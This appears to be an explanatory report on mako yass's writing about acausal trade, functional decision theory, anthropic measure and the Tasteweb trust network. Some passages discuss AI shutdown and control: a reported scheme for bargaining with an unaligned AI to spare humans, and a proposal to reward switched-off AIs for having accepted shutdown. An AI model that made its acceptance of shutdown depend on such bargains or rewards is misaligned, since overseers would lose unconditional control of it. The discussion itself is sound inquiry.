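# mako yass on acausal trade, anthropics and coordination

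## The author, and trade between minds that cannot communicate

mako yass is a writer and designer of social systems who publishes mainly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Most of the writing concerns cooperation: how strangers on a network could come to trust each other, how people with conflicting goals could learn to negotiate, and how agents who can never exchange a message might still act for each other's benefit. A further strand belongs to anthropics, the study of what an observer should conclude from being this observer and not some other one.

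In May 2024, mako yass's self-description on LessWrong was "social system designer". By October 2025, mako yass had changed it to "R&Ds human systems", which was still there in November 2026. On the Effective Altruism Forum, mako yass's bio once read "Longtermist writer, principled interactive system designer" (a longtermist gives great moral weight to the far future). A later bio there, under the handle makoyass, reads "Information system designer" and directs readers to LessWrong for the conceptual and AI writing. mako yass also comments on the Progress Forum.

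One of the longer posts, *Propinquity Cities So Far*, proposes that dense cities use a procedure called Propinquity Optimization, instead of land markets and rent, to decide who gets to be where. One reader objected that owners would then have little reason to improve their property, or to put up tall buildings at all. Other work covers the measure-binding problem (how the chance of being a given observer attaches to physical brains), Tasteweb (a design for webs of trust) and cohabitive games, in which players' goals partly conflict and nobody scores by beating anyone else. By May 2024, mako yass was answering readers' comments on an article about those games.

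The material on acausal trade, by contrast, consists of comments. The LessWrong wiki page *Acausal Trade* collects more than seventy posts on the subject, none credited to mako yass. The remarks on simulated universes are also comments. They are quick replies to other people's questions, so readers have to supply many of the premises.

### Causal and functional decision theory

The subject grew out of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, at the same time, without talking. In this report's own example, each player may give or withhold. A player who gives loses 1, and the other player gains 3. Each ends with 2 if both give and 0 if both withhold. If only one gives, the giver ends with −1 and the other player with 3.

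Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Neither player's choice in this game affects the other's, so a causal reasoner holds the other's choice fixed and sees that giving always lowers its own payoff by 1. Two causal reasoners therefore both withhold and get 0 each, though both would have preferred 2.

In functional decision theory, which mako yass credits to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If the other player runs the same procedure, either both give or both withhold, and both are better off giving.

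Most partners fall between exact copies and wholly unrelated agents. Suppose the partner gives with probability *p* when the agent gives and with probability *q* when the agent withholds. An agent that gives expects 3*p* − 1, and one that withholds expects 3*q*. Giving is better when 3*p* − 1 > 3*q*, or *p* − *q* > 1/3.

| Partner | *p* | *q* | Agent gives | Agent withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
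| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fairly similar reasoner | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Slightly similar reasoner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Generous stranger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The last row shows that even when a partner is almost certain to give, the agent has no reason to give back if the gift does not depend on the agent's choice. That reason depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. Unlike a functional reasoner, a causal reasoner treats the gap as zero whenever no causal path links the two choices.

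Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. *Acausal Trade* gives his example of twenty players who cannot communicate and may each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. If they all reason alike and settle on a definite choice, either everyone asks or no one does, and nobody wins. The best shared policy is for each to ask with probability one in twenty, which produces a single winner about 38% of the time.

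Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each acts on a prediction of what the other will do, and they need not be similar or want the same things. In the wiki's example, one agent values time and another values space, and each may end up with plenty of the resource it cares little about. If the first agent has plenty of space, it can do a lot for the second while giving up little, and it has reason to do so if the second would do the same for it in the reverse case. Both must be good enough at prediction, and each must be able to offer something worth what the other gives up.

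In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, mako yass likened functional decision theory to Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that people act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. The commenter wrote that under the theory "there is no such thing as an independent agent", since others who reason the same way will mirror one's decisions. mako yass similarly read the saying "I am because we are" to mean that I am a certain way because my class of agents is that way, and described the theory as a formal version of a recurring idea that Kant had also attempted to express.

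Kant's rule and functional decision theory are only partly alike. Kant's rule applies even to people who will never return the favour. But a functional decision theorist should withhold from someone who is certain to withhold, or certain to give, because in both cases *p* equals *q*.

### The multiverse thread

Aram Ebtekar's *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* opened the most direct discussion on 1 September 2025. Ebtekar had heard that people working on AI safety should take account of trades across a Tegmarkian multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists as a universe, and wanted to know whether the idea had merit. In such a trade, someone in Universe A who wants the multiverse full of triangles does a favour for an imagined agent in Universe B, who in turn imagines the triangle-lover and makes triangles in Universe B.

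Ebtekar saw two problems. Natural selection should eliminate agents who spend even a small part of their resources this way, because copies of them in B do nothing to prevent their extinction in A. Also, for every universe that rewards some act, another rewards not doing it, and there is no objective way to decide which should count for more.

mako yass joined in with less enthusiasm for the practice than one might expect: "I'm not sure I know any really important multiversal trade protocols." Their usefulness may be limited, the comment suggests, because computation is much the same everywhere, or because humans do not seem to want anything that only an odd kind of computer could supply. Finding good trades is a job for superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

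The more substantial claim is about cheating. In the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who reads faces will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller is going to pay once they reach town. After the rescue, a causal reasoner sees no reason to pay. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice, and the agent sees the money before choosing. In both cases, the other side has already done its part when the agent chooses, so the agent can safely cheat.

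mako yass argued that agents in different universes cannot wait to see the other comply and then defect, because "there's no time-relation between your actions". All an agent knows is that the other will comply only if it works out that the agent is the kind that complies in return. mako yass concluded from this that developers may not need to avoid building an AI on causal decision theory, since such an AI will "usually correct its decision theory later on".

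The first half of this argument is right and answers a common worry, but the second half needs more support than the comment gives. Causal reasoners defect even in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players move at once and neither can wait, so removing the last-minute temptation does not make them cooperate. It is also not obvious why a causal reasoner would rewrite itself. When others can inspect an agent, changing its decision theory causes them to treat it better, which gives it a causal reason to change, but a change made in Universe A has no effect in Universe B.

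A causal reasoner can still have a motive to behave like a trader without revising anything, though only where partners actually run simulations. A remark in the comment points to this possibility: the agent never knows it is "no longer being examined" by a partner's simulation. Suppose an agent in the example above gives probability *s* to being the partner's simulation of it, and cares about what its original receives. If it is the simulation, its giving causes the partner to send 3. If it is the original, it only loses 1 by giving. Even on causal grounds, it should give when 3*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/4.

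In a related dispute under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, one participant held that causal agents would either commit in advance to act like followers of logical decision theory (the family that includes functional decision theory) or lose resources to them. Anthony DiGiovanni answered that following the theory brings no advantage over making the same useful commitments beforehand. The two positions predict much the same conduct when the parties can observe each other, but they differ in the cases mako yass's claim covers, because a commitment the other side cannot observe has no causal payoff.

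The thread also contains a proposal, apparently not by mako yass, about Everett branches, the parallel histories posited by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Its writer imagined that a willingness to trade acausally might be easier to build into an AI than anything else people want. Branches where the AI was successfully aligned, so that it pursues what people want, could then bargain with branches where only the willingness to trade took hold, perhaps for enough to keep some humans alive on a sliver of the universe's resources. The writer called this "a seriously disappointing consolation prize" and was not convinced by it. The idea is much older than the thread. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson, and cites Nate Soares's counter-argument that decision theory is not going to save us.

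Ebtekar's first problem concerns selection. A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, replied that evolution removes causal reasoners because they cannot cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Writing elsewhere on LessWrong in 2026, mako yass went further and denied that Darwinian competition survives high technology, arguing that creatures that cannot prove their beliefs to others make poor trading partners and that deliberate design outpaces "a bunch of idiots actually killing each other". Both arguments explain why trustworthiness is useful among neighbours, but neither answers Ebtekar's narrower point that nothing selects *for* favours to another universe. mako yass's argument does add that, once selection stops, a taste for such favours could persist even if it gave no advantage.

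### Knowing who is out there

One commenter in Ebtekar's thread asked why we should suppose that the other universes exist in any sense that makes trade with them worthwhile. Even in our own universe, the commenter added, nobody knows how much lies outside our light cone (the region that signals could reach us from or that ours could reach). If it is finite, we don't know how many willing traders there are, and if it is infinite, we lack a measure, a rule for weighing infinitely many things against each other.

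"You don't need certainty to do acausal trade," mako yass replied, and called these "baby problems for baby animals". A superintelligence could simulate how civilisations develop, or survey the technological species within its light cone and extrapolate. It would not need to follow any civilisation very far, because values lock in after the singularity, the point at which AI takes over its own improvement.

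This is plainly correct about certainty. If the partner exists with probability *e*, the condition in the example becomes *e*(*p* − *q*) > 1/3, so a partner whose existence is doubtful has to offer better terms. A survey would also be a sensible way to estimate *e* for distant regions that share our physics. It can't help with universes that have other laws, because nobody can sample them and no amount of simulation yields a measure. The argument also depends heavily on the forecast that values will lock in.

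In a separate exchange about whether we live in a simulation, mako yass makes a better argument about unseen things in general. People misuse Occam's razor, mako yass says, when they count the objects a theory implies. Simplicity is a virtue of the laws that generate a world, and simple laws can have crowded and surprising consequences. The theory of gravity implied black holes before anyone had seen one, and mako yass thinks known economics and technology similarly imply simulated worlds, but rejects as invalid the popular argument that physics looks designed to need little computation. Applied to trade, the argument favours partners whose existence follows from physics we already accept. These include Everett branches for anyone who accepts many-worlds, but not Tegmark's other mathematical universes, unless one has already adopted his hypothesis.

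The harshest critic in the thread argued that there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe, so an agent that uses even one atom for one femtosecond to model a particular stranger has given that stranger too much attention. It can at best average over all possible agents, and nearly all of their preferences average out to almost nothing. A defender answered that trade requires only a suitable partner, not the whole multiverse. Many agents with odd, exact tastes might accept the same rough approximation of what they want, and humans who want their own experience to continue past the end of this universe could be satisfied with a tiny share of someone else's resources. In general, a favour is worth giving when *p* − *q* exceeds the giver's loss divided by the benefit, so the threshold is lower for favours that take little and help a lot. The critic was not persuaded,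 because finding one partner does not address the others who want the opposite.

This is Ebtekar's second problem again, and it is the most serious of them all. If the example also includes a rival, as likely and as responsive as the partner, who takes away 3 when the agent gives, the two terms cancel and the agent is left with a loss of 1. Readers of edgecase64's *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026) compared this to Pascal's wager, in which one god's reward for faith has to compete with any number of incompatible gods. Several people in the 2025 thread fell back on defending trade with nearby partners, especially Everett branches, where the weights come from known physics. One participant agreed that both of Ebtekar's problems are considerably weaker in that case. mako yass's surveying method also works best with these partners.

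### Whether the partner's choice depends on yours

edgecase64 defended acausal trades as ordinary trades with a poor signal. People already act without meeting the other party or checking on delivery. A student of history might learn of a vanished civilisation that rewarded apples left in certain places with gifts to charity, judge that its descendants probably still do, and leave an apple.

A commenter pointed out that the story is easy to accept because the descendants will look for the apple, so the apple still causes the donation. If neither side can look, the donor acts on a guess about whether there will be an apple, and the student's choice doesn't affect the donation. For the student to have a reason to leave the apple, the guess must somehow depend on the student's actual choice.

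mako yass asserts exactly this dependence when saying that partners comply only with those whose nature is to comply. Contributors to *Acausal Trade* make the same move against last-minute cheats: a good enough predictor foresees the change of heart as well. For copies of one program this is hard to deny, and edgecase64 expects AI systems to have many copies. For strangers who evolved separately, someone has to say how large the gap between *p* and *q* is. A participant in the 2025 thread asked for that number in a much easier case, a world where agents play Prisoner's Dilemmas against mutated clones of themselves, and nobody had one.

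makoyass has proposed one arrangement that keeps half of the causal link. Developers would retain a copy of every potential superintelligence they switch off, and later reward those that allowed it, in proportion to the bargaining power they gave up and the trust they showed. The AI must act on a prediction about people it may not meet for decades, but those people will be able to see what it did. The proposal assumes, as makoyass notes, that the AI does not mind the wait or a move to new hardware.

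### Pairs, or a society

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch accepted that distant civilisations might have something to offer each other but rejected the usual account of how they would trade, in which A simulates B, who is simulating A, and so on. Critch thinks written arguments are far more efficient, because they can refer to each other without an endless regress. He uses Payor's lemma. Let *x* stand for "we cooperate" and □*x* for "it is provable that *x*". If □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then so is *x*. Agents who will cooperate if they can prove that "if our cooperation is provable, we will cooperate" can therefore reach cooperation through a short proof, without simulating each other. If Critch is right about efficiency, causal reasoners mostly lose the simulation route to trade, since an argument about an agent contains no copy that could mistake itself for the original.

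He also doubts that acausal trade is best analysed in pairs. He thinks a civilisation does better to ask what the whole population of such civilisations would reward or tolerate, and he expects the answers to look like familiar norms, especially norms about consent before crossing a boundary. This eases the problem of the unknown partner, because a civilisation can follow a widely shared norm without knowing about any particular partner. It does not remove the problem, since, as one reader pointed out, most civilisations might detest logarithmic spirals for reasons we cannot guess. The same reader noted that searching for proofs is intractable outside toy games.

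A commenter on edgecase64's post offered another model without pairs, in which the parties let a shared contract, which is itself a computation, influence what each of them does. What the contract does can depend on who signs it, which gives each signatory a say. mako yass has no recorded reply to Critch, but the comment on Kant already suggests a similar view, describing culture, norms and contracts as less abstract implementations of the mirroring in functional decision theory. Critch did not expect the norms to enforce themselves, and strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

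## The probability of being one brain rather than another

In the trading example above, a causal reasoner had reason to give once its probability *s* of being the partner's simulation passed 1/4. The example assumed a value for *s*. To calculate it, an agent would have to judge how likely it is to be a process in someone else's computer rather than the nearly identical one in its own skull, and there is no agreed method for this. mako yass (2021) tried to show how much depends on the missing method in *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding*. The anthropic measure that binds to a brain is the weight that brain gets in such a calculation, and a greater weight means one is more likely to be that brain.

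### Four theories, three answers

The post, dated 30 December 2021, describes two brains. You know you are one of them but can't tell which. They face different fates and must prepare differently, and each cares only about its own outcome. One is an older model with twice the mass of the other. The newer one consists of three copies that run in step and control a single body. mako yass had in mind triple modular redundancy, an engineering method in which three computers process the same input and a majority vote determines the output, so that one faulty machine does no harm.

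The post argues that 1/2, the obvious answer for the probability of being the heavier brain, is hard to defend once one looks at how the brains are built. Each theory it considers gives the two brains weights, and the probability of being the heavier one is its share of the total.

A count theory gives the heavy brain a weight of 1 and the triplicate brain a weight of 3, so the probability of being the heavy brain is 1/4. (One could also count the three copies as a single brain, and mako yass asks which way of counting would matter in nature.) On a mass theory the weights are 2 and 1, because the heavy brain has twice the mass of the three copies combined, and the probability is 2/3. A force theory weights each brain by the physical force, labour or votes it commands. These are equal, so the probability is 1/2. A pattern theory is based only on the computation, which is much the same in both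 brains, so the probability is again 1/2.

These differences can change what a brain should do. In this reference's own example, each brain can prepare for only one fate. Preparing for the heavy brain's fate is worth 10 if you are the heavy brain and nothing otherwise, while preparing for the other fate is worth 15 if you are the triplicate brain and nothing otherwise. If *w* is your probability of being the heavy brain, the expected values are 10*w* and 15(1 − *w*), so preparing for the heavy brain's fate is better only when *w* is above 0.6.

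| Theory | Probability of being the heavy brain | Prepare for the heavy brain's fate | Prepare for the triplicate brain's fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1/4 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| Force or pattern | 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Mass | 2/3 | 6.67 | 5 |

A believer in the mass theory prepares for what will happen to the heavy brain. The others have the same evidence and the same selfish aim, but they do the opposite.

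mako yass recommends against two of the theories. The force theory, on this account, is mostly a way of overlooking the problem. How much a brain can get done in the world has no bearing on the chance of finding oneself inside it, though an agent who cared only about bargaining power could reasonably treat the two as equals.

The pattern theory gets a longer rebuttal. A simulation short of computing power might well run the shared part of the two brains once and attach a few labels for the differences, but physical processes in nature are not compressed like that. Even if our universe is a simulation, some level further up is not, and a theory of measure has to work there too. The pattern theory also has an awkward consequence if a great deal exists, because counting identical moments of experience only once removes the advantage of common moments over rare ones. Suppose, in another of this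 report's own examples, that an ordinary morning occurs identically a million times across a vast universe, and that ten different bizarre mornings occur once each. The chance of a bizarre morning is about one in 100,000 if every occurrence is weighted equally, but 10/11 if every distinct pattern is.

A reader called Owlteeth, who finds the pattern theory intuitive, asked how anyone could know that nature is not compressed, and why base reality couldn't do what a simulation can. mako yass left the question unanswered, replying that the passage was meant to expose some poor reasons for believing the theory, not to refute it conclusively. mako yass relied instead on the bizarre mornings, but was reluctant to press even that point, because a fully worked-out version of the weirdness might conceivably explain quantum physics.

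The argument from bizarre mornings is better, and older. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) asked whether someone who runs on three processors gets three times the weight of someone who runs on one. If not, Yudkowsky wrote, Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of disorder, become a problem in a large enough universe, because ordinary minds would no longer outweigh them by being more common. This counts against the pattern theory for anyone who thinks the universe is that large, but it doesn't help decide between count and mass.

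### From number to mass

mako yass leans towards mass, or more exactly mass-energy, with a good deal of hedging: "something more complicated than mass-energy theory is probably going on". The main embarrassment is that very little of the mass in the universe belongs to anything that thinks. If measure simply followed mass, one would expect to be a cloud of hydrogen.

An earlier April Fools' post by mako yass, *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics*, tried to solve this problem. It started from panpsychism, here meaning that everything that exists has some measure, and argued that people link measure to conscious behaviour from a single case, their own. It then supposed that civilisations eventually spread almost everywhere and turn most matter into machinery for simulating living things. A randomly chosen piece of matter would then usually be part of a living thing.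 mako yass abandoned the idea in the same post because energy runs out, and however long the machines lasted, their matter would spend far longer dead.

By 2021 mako yass had come to suspect that we can learn nothing about this question from the single observation "I am a human brain". If so, the mass theory would not have to explain the hydrogen, but neither it nor its rivals would have any observation in their favour.

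The case for mass comes instead from a thought experiment, which mako yass first presented as fiction. In *The Mirror Chamber*, two minds called Paper and Scissors have such similar experiences that neither can tell which of them has the larger brain, and the story explores why the answer could matter to them. The 2021 post makes the same points with less world-building. The story was republished on 3 November 2022, the date given in *Anthropics*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, but it is older. The 2021 post links to it, and an April Fools' post, *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics*, recommends a short piece on anthropic measure that must be the same story. A comment had linked to the April Fools' post by August 2020, so the story was out by April 2020 at the latest. April 2019 is more likely, since the April Fools' post quotes a joke that the blogger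 Scott Alexander published in April 2018 and dates it to "last year".

mako yass told a reader of the story that measure in proportion to mass is not supposed to be intuitive. Measure in proportion to number is, and the argument leads from one to the other. The step is easiest to see with the Ebborians, the flat creatures in Yudkowsky's *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008), who have some thickness and can split down the middle of it into two thinner copies. After the split there are two thinkers, and on a count theory twice the measure. But the cut adds no matter and changes no thought. If it seems absurd that measure should double at the moment the last thread parts, then the thick creature must have had the double share from the start, and thickness is what counts. mako yass credits the Ebborians as formative, then admits to having perhaps never read about them.

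The reader, Charlie Steiner, who formerly posted as Manfred, did not accept the step. He argued that counting a larger brain as more than one means drawing a boundary inside it, as if each big neuron had a left half that reasons and a right half that belongs to the surroundings. The right halves would then be an enormous channel of input and output for the left ones, but nobody notices such a channel, and Paper and Scissors can't even tell which of them has it. Steiner preferred to define himself by the inputs and outputs he does notice, such as sight and muscle control, which pick out one whole brain whatever its size.

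mako yass replied that people weighed buckets of water for thousands of years without distinguishing the molecules. Measure could be a continuous quantity in the same way, with no inner boundaries, and mako yass expected to end up close to integrated information theory, which ties experience to how tightly the parts of a system affect each other. This deals with the boundaries. Steiner had a second argument, though, which it does not touch. If he can't learn his brain's mass by thinking, he shouldn't assign probabilities as though he had information about it. mako yass asked where the path from number to mass had failed for him, and the exchange stops there. Steiner's argument from ignorance seems to prove more than he needed, since a mind can't tell by thinking whether it runs in triplicate either. It counts against the count theory as much as the mass theory.

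Other readers accepted that measure is continuous but wanted to base it on a different quantity. avturchin suggested the energy used in computation, because one could remove much of a computer's mass without affecting its current computation. mako yass found energy intuitive but wondered why the constant motion of the particles that hold a brain together should not also count. avturchin answered that this motion might be a great many separate computations, each with a tiny weight.

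Nora Belrose made a related objection, that a mass or energy theory would assign less measure to a more efficient brain even if its experiences were the same. She also thought count theories fail because they require hard boundaries between minds. She proposed using information throughput instead, the number of bits a system processes per unit of time, including all parallel copies of a computation. If each of the three copies works as fast as the heavy brain, the triplicate brain has three times the throughput, so the probability of being the heavy brain is 1/4, as on the count theory. mako yass did not reply to the point about efficiency, which is a serious one. On a crude mass theory, engineers who rebuilt an artificial brain at half its weight would halve its measure.

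### Measure and moral concern

mako yass uses the term "compassion measure" for the part of a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much one wants them) that determines how much another being's joy or suffering counts. The post's most consequential claim is that this is "basically the same concept" as the weight that determines the probability of being one brain or another.

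Suppose a kind outsider has to prepare both brains for the same fate. An outsider who weights the heavy brain's welfare by *w* and the other's by 1 − *w* compares 10*w* with 15(1 − *w*), just as a selfish brain did when it did not know which brain it was. An outsider who gives each body equal weight compares 10 with 15 and always picks the triplicate brain's fate, even if both brains believe the mass theory and would rather prepare for the other fate.

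The second policy is consistent with the arithmetic. mako yass argues for the first from introspection, reporting that concern for other people does follow those people's imagined measure, and assumes that readers, as members of the same species, will find the same in themselves. A later comment under the post has a better argument. Someone who imagines living every life would need to know how much of that existence each life takes up. For such a person, self-interest and concern for others are the same thing, so the same weight must apply to both. But few people are that impartial, and the argument doesn't give others a reason to become so.

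If the claim is right, anyone who builds artificial minds needs a theory of measure. mako yass warns that making a heaven for minds with negligible measure would be "a catastrophic waste". The best kind of heaven also depends on which theory is correct. If a fixed stock of matter is divided into ever smaller minds, the total moral weight rises with every division on the count theory, so a benevolent builder should make the minds as small and numerous as possible. On the mass theory the total never changes, and the builder should consider only how good the experiences are. On the pattern theory a second copy of a happy mind adds nothing, so the builder should aim for variety. Similarly, a backup copy of a mind in pain is a second victim on the count theory but adds no harm on the pattern theory.

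A commenter named Signer wrote that compassion measure matches anthropic weight because anthropic weight *is* compassion measure. On this view, there is no objective probability of being the heavy brain, and anthropic weight is only a measure of what an agent cares about. No one could then discover that a heaven had been wasted, because its value would depend on what its makers chose to care about. No one replied to Signer, and the post's appeal to introspection fits Signer's view at least as well as the post's own.

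### Whether there is an answer to find

gwillen pressed a similar doubt with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads the experimenter wakes her once. On tails the experimenter wakes her twice, with a drug in between that erases the first awakening. Each time she wakes she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Let her buy a ticket for *x* that pays 1 on heads. If she buys one ticket per experiment, she breaks even when ½(1 − *x*) = ½*x*, so *x* = 1/2. If she buys one at every awakening, she pays twice on tails and breaks even when ½(1 − *x*) = ½(2*x*), so *x* = 1/3. gwillen took this to mean that the way the bet is set up fixes the probability, and that a bare question about the chance of being agent X may have no answer.

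mako yass replied that the scenario excludes such cases because the brains need to know their own position. Beauty collects the winnings from all her awakenings, whereas each brain gets only what happens to itself. That does make the two problems different. It does not tell a brain what odds to use, however, and gwillen's worry comes back as soon as one tries to find them by betting. Suppose both brains follow one betting policy over many repetitions, and we judge the policy by its total winnings. If the bookmaker pays once per body, the best odds are 1/2. If the bookmaker pays once per copy, the heavy brain's chance comes out at 1/4, and if the stakes are in proportion to brain mass, at 2/3. Every theory in the table has a payment rule that suits it.

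mako yass partly conceded this by posting a passage cut from the original. It wondered whether a utility function can coherently refer to "I" at all. If it can't, the two brains should stop asking which one they are and cooperate for the benefit of whichever beings matter most according to a theory of measure for the whole cosmos, a subject with open problems of its own. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, goes further in this direction. He solves Sleeping Beauty and similar problems by finding the right decision directly, without calculating anthropic probabilities, and shows that the decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Belrose recommended his work to mako yass as a way of deflating the whole question.

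Another reader, ike, called the question meaningless unless it concerned some particular experience. mako yass supplied one: if you found a pair of mirrors and read the model number on the back of your head, what is the probability that it would be the heavier brain's? This answers ike's objection well, but the mirrors can't show which theory is right. However often someone repeats the experiment, one heavy brain and one triplicate brain read their own numbers each time, which leaves open the original question of whether half or a quarter of the observers are heavy. According to the post, each of us has one data point and can't get another without leaving the first behind.

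jollybard's objection concerned what binding could be. Before anyone can say that an experience belongs to a physical system, they have to say that the system implements a certain algorithm. An algorithm is something that would have given other outputs for other inputs, and talk of what would have happened requires an observer who is uncertain about the world. The universe is not uncertain about itself. Binding therefore can't be a basic feature of reality and has to be something that agents construct. mako yass restated the argument and allowed that some accounts of binding treat it as a construct, without saying whether the post's own account could. A mass theory might seem safer here, since mass does not depend on anyone's description. But it still has to say which mass belongs to the brain, and that takes a description of what the brain is doing. Marc Burock's *Antropocentric Bias* (2025)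 argues more generally that anthropic reasoning must either deal openly with consciousness or become redundant. mako yass takes the first course, and says that the two brains clarified the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience.

Belrose later gave up her own proposal after hearing the researcher Vanessa Kosoy discuss infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents too uncertain to settle on a single probability distribution. Such an agent holds a set of distributions and prepares for the worst of them. According to Belrose, Kosoy thinks that the number of copies of an agent has no general definition, and that an agent should ask only whether its computation is running anywhere. In the example above, a brain that has no idea of its *w* and may randomise would prepare for the heavy brain's fate with probability 0.6. It then expects 6 whichever brain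 it is, and no other policy guarantees as much.

mako yass doubted that number of copies is incoherent, since one can at least define how often an experience occurs across all possible universes, with simpler universes weighted more heavily. The reply also complained that an agent that prepares for the worst would be at the mercy of the most bizarre worlds imaginable. Belrose answered that the agent considers only the worst distribution in its set, which need not give such worlds much weight, and that a separate condition excludes worlds where its memories are fake. She then asked what the simplicity of a universe had to do with mass or energy. The thread has no answer to that, and the question exposes a real tension, because weighting by simplicity and weighting by mass are different theories.

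mako yass had moved towards simplicity in answering dadadarren, who held that no rational theory of binding exists. The reply agreed that nobody has one yet but saw no principled reason to stop looking, and proposed falling back on Solomonoff induction, a method that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Applied to brains, it would favour the one whose location takes less to describe. If picking out the heavy brain took one bit less than picking out the other, the odds would be two to one in its favour. mako yass thought this was most of a solution, with gaps. One large gap is that the length of a description depends on the language, and a single bit is enough to reverse the choice in the example.

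Ape in the coat defended the naive answer with an example. A father will drive his child in either a blue car with three passenger seats or a red car with one. Ape in the coat argued that if the child knows nothing about how the father will choose, the probability of each car is 1/2, and it would be wrong to decide without evidence that the universe favours red cars or cars with more seats. mako yass did not reply. One possible answer is that the child exists before the father chooses, whereas nobody exists before being assigned to one of the two brains, so there is no hidden process for a probability of 1/2 to express ignorance about. The even split also depends on treating the two cars, rather than the four seats, as equally likely. But Ape in the coat's complaint about evidence is fair, and it applies to every theory in the post if, as mako yass suspects, the one observation each of us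 has can't tell us anything about binding.

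## Webs of trust for moderation and recommendation

People on a social network usually can't tell which strangers' messages deserve attention. mako yass's remedy is the web of trust, a network in which users endorse other users. Someone who endorses three people can see whom those three endorse, and whom those people endorse in turn, and so find a large group to trust to some extent. Each user starts from their own endorsements, so no central authority has to choose the group.

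Older systems already use webs of trust. Users of the encryption program PGP vouch for each other's identities by signing each other's keys, and the currency Duniter relies on one to stop anyone from claiming its universal dividend twice. mako yass's design, Tasteweb, comes from a LessWrong post of about 2020. It is mainly a way to appoint curators, people whose judgement determines what others see in a category such as good music or important news.

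### Articles, tags, presences and webs

Tasteweb has four basic parts. An article is a piece of content, which may be a post, a reply or a record of an action. A tag is a property, such as "music", that someone says an article has. A presence is one of several identities a user holds, each in a web about a particular quality. A web is a network of endorsements between presences, and its quality indicates which tags its members will use well.

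The tag "music" has a plain meaning, so anyone in a broad web called "uses basic tags correctly" may apply it. "Good music" is a matter of taste, so a listener sees an article under that tag only if the person who tagged it is close to the listener in a web for good taste in music.

A web of trust needs a quality that people who have it can recognise in others. If you endorse Ana for her taste in music, you accept her recommendations and those of the people she endorses. That is reasonable if people with good taste can usually spot it in others. A web for identifying spambots would fail, since spambots have no reason to identify each other. mako yass suggests building a web for the quality "not a spambot" instead, because its members can recognise each other.

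The case for several presences starts with Twitter, which gives each user only one. Followers have to put up with everything a person posts, so people limit themselves to one recognisable brand. A follow also carries so little information that most accounts a few steps out from the ones you follow are ones you wouldn't want. In Tasteweb, a music critic who takes up mushrooms would have a presence for each subject, and readers could endorse one without the other. Separate webs also keep penalties proportionate. If a single web covered spam, rudeness and bad taste, mako yass expects that people would hide parts of themselves for fear of landing in "the same icy hell as spammers".

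One commenter restated the design in terms of "tag trust". Giving someone tag trust for political theory means trusting them to tag political theory and to choose other taggers, and so on recursively. It doesn't mean that they write political theory themselves. The commenter then noticed that a person's tags can be reliable even when their endorsements aren't, since they might follow many theorists to find material but tag only the best of it.

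mako yass welcomed the restatement and proposed that such a person keep two presences, one for research and one for curation, each with its own endorsements. Readers would subscribe to the second. The reply also allowed that the system might need a type of endorsement that stops at the person endorsed. That option seems the safer one, because it does not depend on busy people keeping two sets of endorsements in order.

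### A query for good music

Suppose a listener joins the web for good taste in music and endorses three people there. Each morning, the listener's software searches for that day's articles tagged "good music" from presences that the listener's own presence can reach with a similarity of at least 0.04. The software follows the listener's three endorsements, then the endorsements those people have made, and stops along each path when trust falls below the cutoff. Even if the three people have recommended nothing that day, the listener still receives recommendations from the people they trust.

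The post does not define similarity. Suppose, for example, that trust multiplies along links, every link has a strength of 0.5, and everyone endorses three others. Trust is then 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two, 0.125 after three and 0.0625 after four. After a fifth step it would be about 0.031, which is below the cutoff, so the query reaches at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 presences, and fewer if some people endorse the same person.

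| Strength of each link | Steps within the 0.04 cutoff | Most presences reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 29,523 |
| 0.9 | 30 | More than the number of people alive |

On this assumption, the same cutoff can include a small circle or the whole network, depending on how generously people endorse others. mako yass expected vaguer webs to need tighter limits on how far recommendations travel. A method given in the comments for seeing only your friends also fits the assumption. You trust each friend at 0.9 and set the cutoff at 0.9, which excludes friends of friends as long as nobody trusts anyone at a full 1.

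Suppose Ana, one of the listener's three, has endorsed Ben, and Ben has endorsed an account that starts posting advertisements. The listener marks the advertisements "irrelevant". The software counts these marks, and when too many trace back to one curator, it offers to withdraw the listener's endorsement of that curator. The listener can also see the path from Ana to Ben to the advertiser, and can open what mako yass calls a moderation case, in which the listener presents evidence against an account and asks its endorsers to drop it. If Ben ignores the case, Ana can drop him, and if she does nothing either, the listener can drop her.

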